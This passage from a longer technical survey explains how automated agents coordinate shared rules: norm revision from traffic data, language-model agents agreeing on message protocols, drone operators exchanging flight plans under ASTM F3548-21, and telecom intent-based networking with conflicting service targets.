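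Artikis suggests other safeguards, such as excluding recent arrivals from votes, limiting how many changes one agent may propose and limiting how often the rules may change. Excluding recent arrivals would make it harder for one owner to win a vote by adding many new agents. The two limits would probably not have stopped subjects 3 and 5, because each made only one proposal and the proposals concerned different levels. Two subjects can also change the rules without a vote if one proposes a change, the other seconds it and the rest do not object in time.

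### Fines and speed limits revised from data

In multi-agent systems research, a norm is a rule about what agents should or should not do, often backed by a sanction. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, define revision as replacing one set of norms with another, which may be more relaxed, stricter or simply different. In their later work, a program chooses the revision by observing what agents do. The agents have no vote, and an authority such as a city council sets the goal.

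Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, apply this to fines for speeding on a simulated ring road. The program learns how often the road meets the council's goals when drivers obey the limit and when they violate it. If $v$ is the probability of a violation, then

$$P(\text{goals}) = P(\text{goals} \mid \text{obeyed})\,(1-v) + P(\text{goals} \mid \text{violated})\,v$$

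Suppose the road meets the goals 80% of the time when drivers obey the rules and 40% when they don't. With a violation rate $v$ of 50%, it meets them 60% of the time. To reach 70%, the program has to cut $v$ to 25%.

The program then looks for a fine that will do this. In one of the simulated populations, a quarter of the drivers are cautious and always obey. The rest like to drive fast, and equal numbers of them would pay at most 0, 1 or 2 units to do so. A fine of 1 leaves up to half of all drivers willing to speed, and a fine of 2 leaves a quarter, so the program raises the fine from 1 to 2. If results on the road were better when drivers ignored the limit, the program would lower the fine instead.

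The experiment used 40 or 100 cars, with or without a stationary car blocking one lane, which made four situations. Each situation could have one of four fines, giving 4⁴ = 256 combinations. The goals were for trips to take less than 2.5 times the ideal time and for fewer than 10% of cars to be at a standstill. The researchers tested two speed limits on three mixes of drivers and counted how many steps each search took to find a good combination.

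The method described above needed 5.0 steps on average. A simpler method, which learns only whether violations should rise or fall, needed 14.7. Three searches that ignored the traffic data averaged 92.4 steps, mostly because one of them was very slow. The best of the three needed 31.5 and beat the simpler method in two of the six scenarios.

Both methods assume that the program has accurate figures for the largest fine each type of driver would pay. Independent owners would have a reason to understate that amount, because they could then pay a low fine and keep speeding.

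*Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that revises norms using recorded journeys labelled good or bad. An example of a norm is a ban on exceeding 70 km/h from the 2nd kilometre of a motorway until the 7th. In the experiment, a journey over 10 km was good if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's peak carbon dioxide emissions stayed below 100 grams per second. The program had the labels but not these criteria. It generated variants of the norm with different speeds, places or vehicle types, and chose the one that best allowed the good journeys and forbade the bad ones.

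The researchers ran 100 simulations, each with 1,500 vehicles and a randomly chosen speed limit that a quarter of the drivers ignored. On average, the original norms sorted 54% of journeys correctly and the revised norms sorted 78% correctly. On journeys from a separate simulation with no speed limit, accuracy rose only from 50% to 59%. Drivers behave differently under different rules, so data collected under the old rule are a weaker guide to behavior under the new one. The test measured how well a norm sorts recorded journeys, not whether traffic improves once the norm is in force.

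Dell'Anna and colleagues describe a case in which the program would make things worse. If a very low speed limit causes a traffic jam, every driver obeys the limit and every journey is bad. The data then contain only journeys that obeyed the norm but that it should have forbidden, so the program can only make the limit stricter. They suggest collecting data under several norms, or under none.

### Protocol documents written by language models

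Language models can write new rules themselves, at least for exchanging messages. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) introduced Agora, in which agents start in ordinary language and agree on a fixed format once they start repeating an exchange. They record the format in a *protocol document*, a plain-text description with everything another agent needs to use it.

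In one demonstration, an agent that takes bookings for guided tours of London asks another agent for weather forecasts. They agree that each request will contain a place and a date, and each reply the temperature in degrees Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four words for the weather. Each agent then writes a short program to handle its side, so neither needs a language model to write or read the messages. Negotiating the format and writing the programs cost $0.043, compared with $0.020 for each exchange in ordinary language, so the agents save money from the third use onwards.

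A larger demonstration had 85 assistants and 15 agents that provided services such as taxis and hotel bookings. They ran on three language models and could share documents through three databases. The researchers told the agents where to find each other but left them to work out how to communicate. In one chain of exchanges, a restaurant's agent took an order and requested a driver from a delivery service, which checked the roads with a traffic agent. A thousand requests cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 when the agents used only ordinary language. The gap widened during the run as more documents became available.

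These costs reflect the models and prices of 2024, and the saving depends on how often agents repeat the same kind of request. One team set up all 100 agents, so the demonstration does not test how rivals would negotiate. A protocol document need only cover the wording and meaning of messages, so a restaurant's agent could follow the format perfectly and still fail to deliver the food.

*Beyond Message Passing*, an April 2026 review of agent protocols, credits Agora with lowering the cost of repeated communication while staying flexible enough to handle new or one-off tasks. This assessment covers Agora's design but not whether companies will adopt it.

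### Agents that relied on the old rules

Agora identifies each protocol document by its *hash*, a fingerprint of the text like the one in the first design for P3P. A revised document has a different hash, so it never replaces the old one without notice. Every message includes the hash of the document it follows. An agent can keep using the old version with any partner that still accepts it, and a partner that no longer accepts it can reply with an error message.

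This works because two agents can choose a format without affecting anyone else. The subjects that share a processor can't do the same, because they must all use one queue. Suppose subject 1 is first in line and has committed to deliver a result to a customer by noon. The switch to a random draw may make it break that commitment, though neither subject 1 nor the customer has revised anything. Relaxing a shared rule can do similar harm, as when the depot stops requiring users to return the van clean.

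Designers therefore have to specify what happens to a rule's effects after its repeal. Artikis cites Guido Governatori and colleagues, who formalised repeals that cancel all of a rule's effects and repeals that leave some or all of its earlier effects in place. Under the second kind, subject 1 could keep its position and the draw would apply only to later requests. A rule change also takes time to spread. Constantin Serban and Naftaly Minsky designed a method for distributed systems that allows for a period in which different enforcement devices apply different versions of a law.

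Frequent rule changes make all of this harder. Artikis used a program to check the voting system and found cases in which a successful vote led to rules with an expected utility below the minimum, which immediately obliged the subjects to propose another change. Limiting each proposal's distance from the current rules slows such swings, but the rules can still drift far through many small changes. If the limit is too tight, agents may have no permitted change from most rule sets. Artikis suggests checking the thresholds for this problem in advance and perhaps letting designated agents widen them temporarily when conditions change sharply.

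The designer can test all 24 rule sets for contradictions because they are known before the system starts. Agents that write their own protocol documents, or a program that generates new norms from data, may produce a rule that nobody has checked. Somebody would then have to test it while the system was running, which Artikis avoided because it takes too long.

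## Delivery drones that share flight plans with competitors

Wing and Flytrex deliver food and shopping by drone in the same suburbs of Dallas. Air traffic controllers do not separate drones at the low altitudes where they fly, and the pilots are too far away to watch for other aircraft, so the two competitors keep their drones apart by exchanging flight plans automatically. The rules of the exchange are fixed, unlike those of the shared processor, but the plans can change at any moment, even mid-flight.

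Most of these rules come from F3548-21, the *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), published by the standards body ASTM International. A UAS, or unmanned aircraft system, is a drone with its ground equipment. Each operator files its plans through a service, which may be its own software or another company's. The services find each other through a shared directory and exchange the details directly, and no central controller approves the plans.

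### What an operator declares

An operator declares an *operational intent*, which is a set of volumes of airspace, each with an earliest entry time and a latest exit time. The intent also has a priority and a state. Suppose that Kestrel, an invented delivery company, plans a flight to a customer across a river. The outward leg might look like this:

| Volume | Height | Earliest entry | Latest exit |
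|---|---|---|---|
| Circle around the depot | 0–60 m | 12:00 | 12:02 |
| Corridor across the river | 40–60 m | 12:01 | 12:05 |
| Circle around the customer's house | 0–60 m | 12:04 | 12:08 |

The volumes overlap slightly so the drone is always inside at least one of them. An intent is therefore a constraint the operator places on its own aircraft. It includes no goal, customer or cargo, though a competitor could guess the delivery address from the last volume.

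ASTM has operators share volumes instead of routes because how far a drone strays from its route depends on the aircraft, its software and the wind. Kestrel's service has this information and can make the volumes wide enough to allow for this, so other services only have to compare shapes and times. If operators shared only routes, every service would need an up-to-date model of every competitor's aircraft.

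The width of a corridor can reflect three errors: in defining the path, in following it and in measuring the drone's position. If the errors are independent, engineers usually combine them as

$$E = \sqrt{E_{\text{path}}^2 + E_{\text{flight}}^2 + E_{\text{position}}^2}$$

With errors of 2, 6 and 9 metres, $E$ is 11 metres, so Kestrel would need a corridor 22 metres wide.

Under ASTM's definition, two intents conflict if a volume from one shares at least one point with a volume from the other and their times overlap. The test is quick but conservative, since it can flag two drones that would pass through the same volume minutes apart. Authorities can publish closed or restricted areas in the same format. ASTM calls these areas "constraints", which is narrower than the word's usual meaning.

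### One delivery from plan to landing

Heron, another invented company, already has an accepted plan to cross the same stretch of river between 12:03 and 12:04 at a height of 50 to 70 metres. Kestrel's flight then goes through these steps:

1. **Discovery.** Kestrel's service asks the directory which intents lie near its route. The directory holds only rough locations and contact details. It never misses a real overlap but sometimes lists a flight that is merely close by.
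2. **Comparison.** Kestrel's service fetches the exact volumes from Heron's service and finds that the two flights overlap above the river.
3. **Replanning.** Kestrel could fly lower, take another route or wait. It delays the whole flight by four minutes, so its river slot becomes 12:05 to 12:09.
4. **Acceptance.** Kestrel's service files the new plan with the directory. From then on, it must give the details to any service that plans a flight nearby.
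5. **Activation.** Shortly before take-off, Kestrel tells its service that the flight is about to start. The service checks again for changes and activates the intent.
6. **Deviation.** Over the river, a gust pushes the drone out of its corridor. Kestrel's service marks the intent as nonconforming, adds a volume that covers where the drone may go and alerts Heron's service if Heron has a flight nearby.

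Heron then decides for itself whether to change course. Its service can now request the position of Kestrel's drone, which it could not do while the drone was following its plan. If the drone returns to its corridor, Kestrel's service removes the extra volume and the intent becomes active again.

| State | Meaning | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The plan is on file and has no forbidden conflict | Activated, nonconforming, contingent or ended |
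| Activated | The operator is using the plan | Nonconforming, contingent or ended |
| Nonconforming | The drone is outside its planned space or times but may recover | Activated, contingent or ended |
| Contingent | The drone can no longer keep to its plan | Ended |

A flight that stays nonconforming for too long becomes contingent automatically. Kestrel's service then replaces the original volumes with its best estimate of where the drone will go, which may be a short path to an emergency landing or, if the operator has lost control, everywhere it could reach on its remaining battery. These volumes may overlap other plans, because warning other operators accurately is now more important than avoiding overlaps.

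### When one plan is stale

Kestrel's comparison is useful only if Heron's plan stays the same until Kestrel files. To check this, the directory gives every intent a version number (in practice, an opaque string of characters) that changes with each revision. A service that files or activates a plan must list the current version numbers of all the relevant intents, or the directory rejects the request. Programmers use similar checks to avoid overwriting each other's work.

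Suppose that Heron revises its plan while Kestrel's service is working:

1. At 11:50:00, Kestrel's service reads version 1 of Heron's plan, with the crossing at 12:03. It decides to delay its own flight by four minutes.
2. At 11:50:01, Heron postpones its crossing to 12:06. Kestrel has filed nothing yet, so Heron's service finds no conflict, and the directory records the change as version 2.
3. At 11:50:02, Kestrel's service files the delayed plan and lists version 1. The directory refuses it and identifies Heron's intent as the one that has changed.
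4. Kestrel's service fetches version 2. The delayed plan would now conflict with Heron's flight, but the original one would not, so Kestrel files that with version 2 and the directory accepts it.

Without the check, both companies would have had an accepted plan for the river at 12:06, and each would have believed it had looked.

The directory checks that a service has the other plans, but not that it has avoided them. In one test from InterUSS, an open-source project that tests these services, a service files an intent that overlaps two others. The directory refuses the new intent while either of their version numbers is missing and accepts it once both are included. The directory therefore does only part of a coordinator's job, and each operator's software has to compare the plans.

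Every refusal also causes delay, because the service has to fetch, compare and file again. *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (Jessen, 2025) measured this delay in a simulation at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Two services had 40 flights on file when an authority closed some airspace, and all 40 had to be replanned. At the same time, a drone already in the air left its planned volumes and had 60 seconds to get a new plan accepted before it became contingent.

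When the 40 requests arrived within 30 seconds, the slowest 5% of conflict checks took nearly 30 seconds or more. That would take about half of the airborne drone's minute, before anyone had worked out a route or sent it to the aircraft. Often, by the time a service finished a check, another service had filed first and the check was out of date. Jessen concludes that the method may not suit heavier traffic and that urgent changes in flight may need priority. The simulation ran on one computer with the laboratory's own software, so the 30-second figure may not apply to commercial services, but the repeated refusals follow from the design.

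### Who gives way

F3548-21 specifies how services detect a conflict but deliberately lets them decide how to resolve it, so that they can compete to find better routes. The aviation regulator determines who must look for a solution by setting priority levels and deciding whether flights with the same priority level may overlap.

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| One flight has a higher priority | The other has to plan around it |
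| Same priority, overlap forbidden | The flight that filed first keeps its plan |
| Same priority, overlap allowed | Both keep their plans, and both operators receive a notification |

A regulator might allow overlap between hobby pilots, for example, who can see each other's drones and keep them apart by eye. Elsewhere, the police could file a higher-priority plan that crosses Kestrel's accepted one, and Kestrel would have to change its own. If a service cannot find a free route before take-off, the drone does not take off. If the problem arises in the air, the crew has to avoid the other aircraft by some means outside the standard.

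The US Federal Aviation Administration's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) describes how this worked with six competing services. The final demonstrations, in April 2023, involved 344 real and simulated flights at two groups of test sites. With most of the services, operators needed an average of one attempt to get a plan accepted, although one plan took six. Operators could see everyone else's plans, which helped them avoid conflicts. They had to change accepted plans mainly because of higher-priority flights and new airspace restrictions. The agency expects people to struggle with manual replanning as traffic becomes more complicated.

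Higher-priority flights are likely to become more common. According to Police1's *Preparing public safety for the next era of shared airspace*, more than 10,000 US public safety agencies have drone programmes, and the FAA approves about 125 operations a month that send a drone to an emergency ahead of the crew. If regulators give all of these flights priority, delivery companies will have to replan more often.

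### Why NASA's trials included negotiation

Before F3548-21, NASA tested a version in which operators could negotiate. If two plans overlapped, the operators' services could exchange messages and agree to keep both, provided the operators had another way to keep the aircraft apart, such as onboard sensors. This saves airspace because drones with overlapping volumes rarely meet. In a crowded area, forcing every flight to plan around every other might leave some with no route.

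*Strategic Deconfliction Performance* (Rios, Homola et al., 2020) analysed 327 real and simulated flights from trials in Nevada and Texas. Among them, 208 pairs overlapped with an agreement, involving 185 flights (57%). Only 8 pairs overlapped without an agreement, all of them simulated. NASA had designed the scenarios to be dense, so ordinary traffic would probably need fewer agreements.

In seven of the eight unresolved pairs, both flights belonged to the same service. Rios and colleagues suspect that some services checked each flight plan against competitors' plans but not against their own other plans. A directory that only compares version numbers might not catch this mistake, so they recommend testing for it before a service may take part.

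The negotiations were often crude. Services were short of time and had no complete protocol to follow, so some adopted blanket rules, such as accepting every request from a simulated aircraft or rejecting every request that involved a real one. Rios and colleagues warn that a complicated protocol may encourage such shortcuts because implementing it properly takes so much effort.

In one case, a real drone took off even though its plan overlapped a simulated drone's plan and there was no agreement on the overlap, probably because the other service had refused. An authority then closed the area with only a couple of minutes' warning instead of the planned five. The real drone had permission to enter the closed area and left its declared volumes to do so without updating its plan. The simulated drone had to leave, and its only way down was through airspace the real drone had declared. Judging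 by the records, the simulated drone would seem to be at fault for flying through another drone's volumes, but the real drone caused the problem first.

F3548-21 has no equivalent negotiation, and the regulator decides in advance which overlaps are acceptable. As with P3P, this simplifies the software but rules out some solutions. For example, two operators with good sensors can't agree to share a corridor if the regulator has forbidden overlaps at their priority level.

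### The advantage of filing first

First-filed priority is simple, but it favours operators who know their schedules early. A company that inspects a railway every Tuesday can file days ahead, while a company that delivers hot meals learns each address minutes before take-off. ASTM states that F3548-21 contains no requirements for fairness between operators.

An early filer can also gain by declaring more airspace or time than it needs. Kestrel could make its river corridor 200 metres wide instead of 22 and hold it for half an hour, which would make the corridor easier to stay inside and keep Heron out. ASTM intends operators to use the smallest volumes that are safe, but it has no firm rule against larger ones beyond a limit on how complex their shapes may be. Oversized volumes are harder to fit between plans that others have already filed, but this matters little to a company that usually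 files first.

When services suddenly rush to submit flight plans, fractions of a second can matter. In Jessen's simulation, one service could never get a particular flight accepted under normal conditions, because a competing service always submitted its plans first. As Jessen slowed the competitor's connection to the directory, the flight's chances improved. The flight and its competitor's were linked only through a chain of conflicts with other flights, so the outcome depended on the order in which the directory accepted those. A company could therefore gain access to airspace by moving its computers closer to the directory, and an attacker could take that access away by flooding the company's connection.

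Supporters of the present rule reply that fairness was a small concern at the traffic levels of the FAA's test, since most plans succeeded at the first attempt. The standard also requires services to keep records that could help in designing fairness rules later, and the FAA expects the industry to draw up operating practices for its approval. Supporters add that the directory can record for itself when a plan arrived, whereas a rule that favoured the more valuable flight would give each company a reason to exaggerate, much as Zlotkin and Rosenschein's agents gained by misstating what their goals were worth.

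These replies are reasonable while airspace is plentiful, but they would be weaker in a city where one company had filed flight plans for most of the useful corridors at lunchtime.

### Does the drone stay inside its volumes?

Under F3548-21, operators must build their intents so that the drone is inside them for at least 95% of the flight time. On a 20-minute flight, it may spend up to one minute outside. The operator's service can monitor this by comparing the drone's position reports with the plan, and it also treats a long gap in those reports as nonconformance.

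The position reports come from the operator's own drone, and competitors cannot request them during routine flight. Heron therefore depends on Kestrel's service to report a deviation. An outsider with a radio receiver could check some flights, since US rules require most drones to broadcast their identity and location. A separate service in the standard checks whether operators break the 95% rule over many flights and notifies those that do. In 2023, the FAA found that this long-term monitoring still needed work.

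Even perfect compliance leaves a gap, according to Xue, Kuo and colleagues, in *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations*. In this NASA-led study from 2024, they point out that the 95% rule does not limit how far a drone may stray during the other 5%. Two volumes may also touch without overlapping, with nothing to separate a drone at the edge of one from a drone at the edge of the other. To calculate the risk, they assumed that each drone's position follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The expected number of collisions per flight hour is then

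$$R = \frac{\sum_i P_i\,t_i}{\sum_j T_j}$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that the two drones in pair $i$ are close enough to collide, $t_i$ is the time in hours for which both their volumes are active and $T_j$ is the flight time of drone $j$. For two volumes that are active together for one minute, in one hour of total flight time, they obtained these results:

| Arrangement of the two volumes | Gap between them | Collisions per flight hour |
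|---|---|---|
| At an acute angle | None | 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| At an acute angle | 150 m | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Side by side | None | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Side by side | 30 m | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

All four arrangements satisfy the 95% rule and the ban on overlap, yet the highest collision risk is about 3,700 times the lowest. If a regulator's target were one collision in 10 million flight hours, the risk for the volumes that lie side by side without a gap would be 35 times the target.

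Xue and colleagues therefore propose two additions. Operators would have to show what distribution their drones' positions follow, and services would have to leave enough space between volumes to meet the target. The figures depend on positions following a bell curve, and a drone with a faulty compass may drift much farther than expected under that curve. Larger gaps also leave room for fewer flights, so the researchers consider their method suitable only for light traffic.

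### Eight thousand deliveries near Dallas

In 2025, Wing and Flytrex became the first commercial drone operators in the United States to coordinate their flights automatically, in an area near Dallas. A Flytrex press release, *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (sUAS News, 2026), reports that the two companies made about 8,000 deliveries in shared airspace around Little Elm and Wylie in January and February 2026. They flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, for more than 10 hours a day, and the release reports "zero airspace conflicts". At Wylie, Wing's base is 1.36 miles (2.2 km) from the centre of Flytrex's area.

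These companies are competitors with real customers, so the result is more convincing on some points than any of the trials. It shows that two companies can run the exchange every day without phoning each other. It is weaker evidence about safety. If "conflict" has ASTM's meaning, an overlap between plans, a working system produces zero conflicts almost by definition, since the services avoid filing overlapping plans. The release gives no figures for how many plans the companies had to change, how long customers waited as a result or how often drones left their volumes. Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service* (2026) repeats the release's figures and attributes them to the operators.

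The number of flights is also small for measuring rare accidents. If the flights were independent, 8,000 without a collision would show with 95% confidence only that collisions occur less than about once in 2,700 flights. The system was also lightly loaded, averaging about 260 deliveries a day across two sites, whereas Jessen's simulated services slowed down when 40 plans arrived in half a minute. But daily flights rose 215% from January to February.

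### Planning ahead or avoiding in flight

In October 2026, Wing and the manufacturer Robinson Helicopter disagreed over whether to separate low-flying aircraft by planning ahead or by adjusting in flight, Aviation Week reported in *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges*. The two approaches can work together, but F3548-21 covers only planning ahead.

Planning ahead gives services time to look for a good route, whereas an onboard system that reacts at the last moment may swerve into another aircraft's path. But events can upset a plan faster than services can approve a new one. In *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation*, Sabet (2026) gives examples such as a blocked landing pad or a failing navigation signal, and proposes a layer between advance planning and emergency avoidance in which nearby drones talk directly by radio.

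Each drone regularly broadcasts its position and what it intends to do in the next few seconds. When two drones need the same space, one proposes who should go first and the other can commit to that order. Commitments expire quickly, so if a message gets lost, neither drone relies on an old one. This exchange restores a limited form of the negotiation that F3548-21 leaves out. In tests that combined real drones with simulated ones, the system worked at low to moderate density. As traffic thickened or radio reception worsened, drones had to fall back on more cautious behaviour, so direct messages would be least helpful in crowded airspace, where drones most need to coordinate.

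Companies have begun developing products for this layer. Skypuzzler says its "digital air traffic controller" could separate drones in flight once traffic becomes denser, according to Aviation Week's *Skypuzzler Targets Tactical Deconfliction As Drone Ops Scale*. The company has an interest in that forecast, but Jessen's results also suggest that replanning through the directory will eventually become too slow.

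### Aircraft that declare nothing

Helicopter pilots usually don't file an operational intent, and many hobby pilots don't either. F3548-21 does not cover their aircraft, except where an authority publishes a restricted area around a planned flight. Sharing flight plans therefore protects a drone only from collisions with other drones whose operators also share their plans.

Airbus' *Strategic Deconfliction Increases Operational Safety in Simulation* describes simulations of drone traffic over Denver, run with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, in which aircraft kept to their plans 95% of the time. One scenario had only simple out-and-back flights, and the other combined deliveries, medical transport and inspections of roads and railways. When participation was high, sharing plans prevented 99% of mid-air collisions. When only 75% of flights took part, the benefit fell by 25% in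 the simple scenario and by 41% in the mixed one, so sharing plans would have prevented roughly 74% and 58% of collisions.

Much of the drop follows from simple arithmetic. If 75% of drones take part, both drones in a random pair will be participants 56% of the time (0.75²). In the other 44% of pairs, at least one drone's plans are hidden from the other. The researchers used Airbus's own simulator and prototype services but left out weather and restricted airspace, either of which could make the results worse.

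US operators currently need special approvals to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. As proposed in August 2025, the FAA's Part 108 rule for routine flights of this kind would replace many of these approvals with a standard process and have operators use approved data services to keep their drones apart. For crewed aircraft, the FAA's approach depends on pilots making themselves visible electronically, as Commercial UAV News notes. The rule would put pressure on them to do so by giving drones right of way in many places over aircraft that do not broadcast their position.

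The final version of the Part 108 rule was due on 7 December 2026. On 3 December, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that it was still under federal review.

The proposed right of way would give a helicopter owner a reason to buy a transmitter, but it would not help a pilot without one spot a small drone in time to give way. Broadcasting a position is also only status sharing, which is Class A on the SAE scale. A drone that receives the signal has the helicopter's position but not its next turn, so it must still be able to avoid the helicopter in flight.

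## Telecom networks that reconcile competing service targets

In a phone network, a customer can declare a result and leave the operator's software to work out how to produce it, whereas a drone operator's declaration specifies where the aircraft will be and when. An ambulance service might require its video to arrive within 20 milliseconds without specifying which masts or cables carry it. Engineers call this intent-based networking. Conflicts arise because many requests share the same equipment, and because the operator's own programs keep adjusting that equipment.

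*Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022) defines intent as a set of goals a network should meet and outcomes it should deliver, without instructions on how to achieve them. The document, also known as RFC 9315, records the consensus of an internet research group and is not a standard. One of its examples of intent is to keep a customer's traffic off a certain vendor's equipment even if service gets worse. Assigning an address to an interface is a configuration step, and "raise an alert when this link is too busy" is a rule, so neither counts as intent. If two rules clash, software that has only the rules cannot determine their purpose, so a person or another program has to step in. Software that has the goals can look for another way to meet both goals.

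### The ambulance service's intent

TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers, publishes a formal vocabulary for writing intents, the TM Forum Intent Ontology. The ambulance service's intent might contain these parts:

| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the intent applies to | The data connection for ambulances in one district |
| Delivery expectation | What the network must provide | A live video service |
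| Property expectation | How well the service must perform | Both of the conditions below |
| Conditions | Tests that are either true or false | At least 40 Mbit/s; average delay of no more than 20 ms |
| Reporting expectation | What the network must report | A report every 15 minutes, and at once if a condition fails |

The service can also limit the intent to certain circumstances, such as the night shift. TM Forum's *TR291A Intent Validity* (2022) lets the service write these circumstances into the intent so that the network's software can apply them.

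A file can follow the rules of the data format and still make no sense as an intent. *TIO-SHACL* (Martins, Mokrushin and Orlic, 2026) gives the example of someone who requires a throughput of at least 320 kbit/s but forgets to declare throughput as something the network measures, so the software has nothing to compare with the 320. Martins and colleagues at the equipment maker Ericsson found that the ontology had no formal method for catching such mistakes, so they wrote one and developed it against 133 test intents, about half of them deliberately faulty. The method also catches misplaced conditions and intents with no test to evaluate.

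A well-formed intent may still be impossible to meet or incompatible with another intent. Two companies may also interpret it differently. *Beyond 5G4Data Minimal Viable Scenario*, a plan for a Norwegian research testbed, points out that the ontology defines only syntax, so the meaning of intents can vary widely between uses.

### Owners and handlers

Each intent has an owner, which creates and manages it, and a handler, which has to fulfil it. In practice both are programs. 3GPP's *Intent driven management for network slicing* (2023) describes how they interact. (3GPP is the partnership that writes mobile network standards, and Ericsson, Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica submitted this paper to it.) For the ambulance service, the sequence would be:

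1. The owner sets the intent.
2. The handler validates it and accepts it.
3. The handler configures the network and reports whether it meets each expectation.
4. The owner can modify the intent, for instance to request 50 Mbit/s during a major incident.
5. The handler keeps working on the intent until the owner removes it.

3GPP also lets an owner suspend an intent without deleting it. The handler must keep checking in step 5 because a network that meets an intent today may gradually stop meeting it as conditions change, which Clemm and colleagues call intent drift. The handler corrects drift automatically where it can. Otherwise it alerts a person, who may have to change the intent.

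A handler often controls only part of the network, so it also acts as an owner, setting intents for other handlers. Suppose the ambulance service's handler divides the 20 ms into 10 ms for the radio link, 6 ms for the cables and 4 ms for the core network, the central computers that route the traffic. If the cable network's handler can manage only 9 ms, the total comes to 23 ms. The first handler must then save 3 ms elsewhere or report back to the ambulance service.

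Intents from different customers can also affect one another further down the chain. In *Intent-Driven Management for Multi-Vertical End-to-End Network Slicing Services*, Xie, Gomes and colleagues work through a case with an entertainment company, a port and a car maker. The entertainment company's requirements include a delay of no more than 20 ms and at least 30 Gbit/s of download capacity. Together the three customers need six *slices*, separate logical networks that run on the same equipment. To avoid waste, the operator sets up only four and has some of the requirements share a slice. The customers don't see this arrangement, although it can make one customer's service depend on another's traffic.

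### What a requester can find out first

Before committing, an owner may want to know what the network can do. TM Forum has defined three optional exchanges for this:

| Exchange | What the owner learns or decides |
|---|---|
| PROBE/ESTIMATE | What would happen if it set a particular intent |
| BEST/PROPOSAL | The strictest requirements the handler could meet |
| JUDGE/PREFERENCE | Which of several achievable outcomes it prefers |

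The ambulance service could use the second to ask for the shortest delay available with at least 40 Mbit/s. According to TM Forum's *TR291C Proposal of Best Intent Model v3.4.0*, an owner can ask again once the service is running, in case the network can now do better.

In the third exchange, the handler sends only the predicted results of each option, not its technical plans. 3GPP's *Rel-19 CR TS 28.312 Negotiation on intent fulfilment* (2024), a proposal from Nokia, ZTE, Samsung and Huawei, shows why the handler needs the owner's opinion. An owner asks only for a 20% cut in energy use. One option shrinks the area the network covers, and another reduces the number of users it can serve. Both satisfy the intent as written, so the handler has no basis for choosing. Under the proposal, the owner could pick one, score each from 0 to 100, or supply a formula for the relative importance of its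 targets. If an intent proved impossible, the owner could also request suggested changes to that intent or to its other intents.

The 2023 paper notes that TM Forum's specification has no explicit way to reserve resources, so another customer may take the capacity after the owner receives an estimate but before the owner sets the intent. The exchanges are also optional, so a handler might not support them.

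### An emergency service and a sleeping cell

Some targets conflict no matter how much capacity the network has. 3GPP mentions intents that combine targets for transmission power and coverage area. If an owner caps the power too low to cover the required area, no handler can satisfy both targets. A handler can detect this kind of conflict by examining a single intent.

Other clashes are over capacity. Suppose two radio cells, A and B, cover the same district and can each carry 100 Mbit/s. The ambulances use B and need their 40 Mbit/s throughout the night. The operator also has an intent to use 20% less energy between 01:00 and 05:00. Its energy-saving program proposes to put A to sleep for the whole period, which would move A's traffic to B.

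| Time | Ordinary traffic on A | Ordinary traffic on B | Load on B with A awake | Load on B with A asleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01:00–02:00 | 30 Mbit/s | 45 Mbit/s | 85 Mbit/s | 115 Mbit/s |
| 02:00–04:30 | 20 Mbit/s | 30 Mbit/s | 70 Mbit/s | 90 Mbit/s |
| 04:30–05:00 | 30 Mbit/s | 45 Mbit/s | 85 Mbit/s | 115 Mbit/s |

The proposal would overload B for an hour and a half, which conflicts with the ambulances' intent. The two intents are still compatible, because the energy-saving program can change its proposal without giving up its goal. If each cell uses 0.8 kW awake and 0.2 kW asleep, the pair would normally use 6.4 kWh over the four hours. Letting A sleep only from 02:00 to 04:30 saves 1.5 kWh, or 23%, and leaves the ambulances enough capacity.

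Now suppose a major incident raises the ambulances' requirement to 50 Mbit/s. With A asleep, B would have no spare capacity even in the quietest hours, so A has to stay awake and the network can't meet the energy target. This time the intents themselves conflict, and one of them must be relaxed.

### Programs that interfere without touching the same setting

The hardest clashes to find are indirect. Two programs change different settings, and both changes affect the same measure. Delay is a good example because it rises steeply as a cell fills up. In the simplest model of a queue, the average delay is

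$$T = \frac{s}{1-\rho}$$

where $s$ is the time it takes to send a packet when the cell is idle and $\rho$ is the share of capacity in use. If $s$ is 1 ms, the delay is 2 ms at half load, 10 ms at 90% and 25 ms at 96%.

On the ordinary night, the ambulances need 40 Mbit/s. A third cell, C, is crowded, so a load-balancing program adjusts the signal strength at which phones leave C. This moves 6 Mbit/s of traffic to B.

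| Between 02:00 and 04:30 | Load on B | Average delay on B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither program acts | 70 Mbit/s | 3.3 ms |
| Only the load balancer acts | 76 Mbit/s | 4.2 ms |
| Only the energy saver acts | 90 Mbit/s | 10 ms |
| Both act | 96 Mbit/s | 25 ms |

Each action is safe alone, but together they break the 20 ms limit. One program changed A's power and the other changed a setting on C, so a coordinator that checked only for programs changing the same setting would miss the conflict. Neither program's goal mentions ambulances or delay. An operator could protect the ambulances by giving their traffic a separate queue, but everyone else would then have a longer delay.

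A coordinator can catch such a clash only if it can predict what each action will do to the rest of the network. 3GPP acknowledges that the effect of energy-saving actions on users' service is hard to evaluate in advance. Hossain and Aljoby (2026), in *AI-driven Intent-Based Networking Approach for Self-configuration of Next Generation Networks*, point out that diagnosis afterwards is also hard, because a single fault can degrade several services at once, making it difficult to tell the cause from its effects.

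### From counter-offers to checks before action

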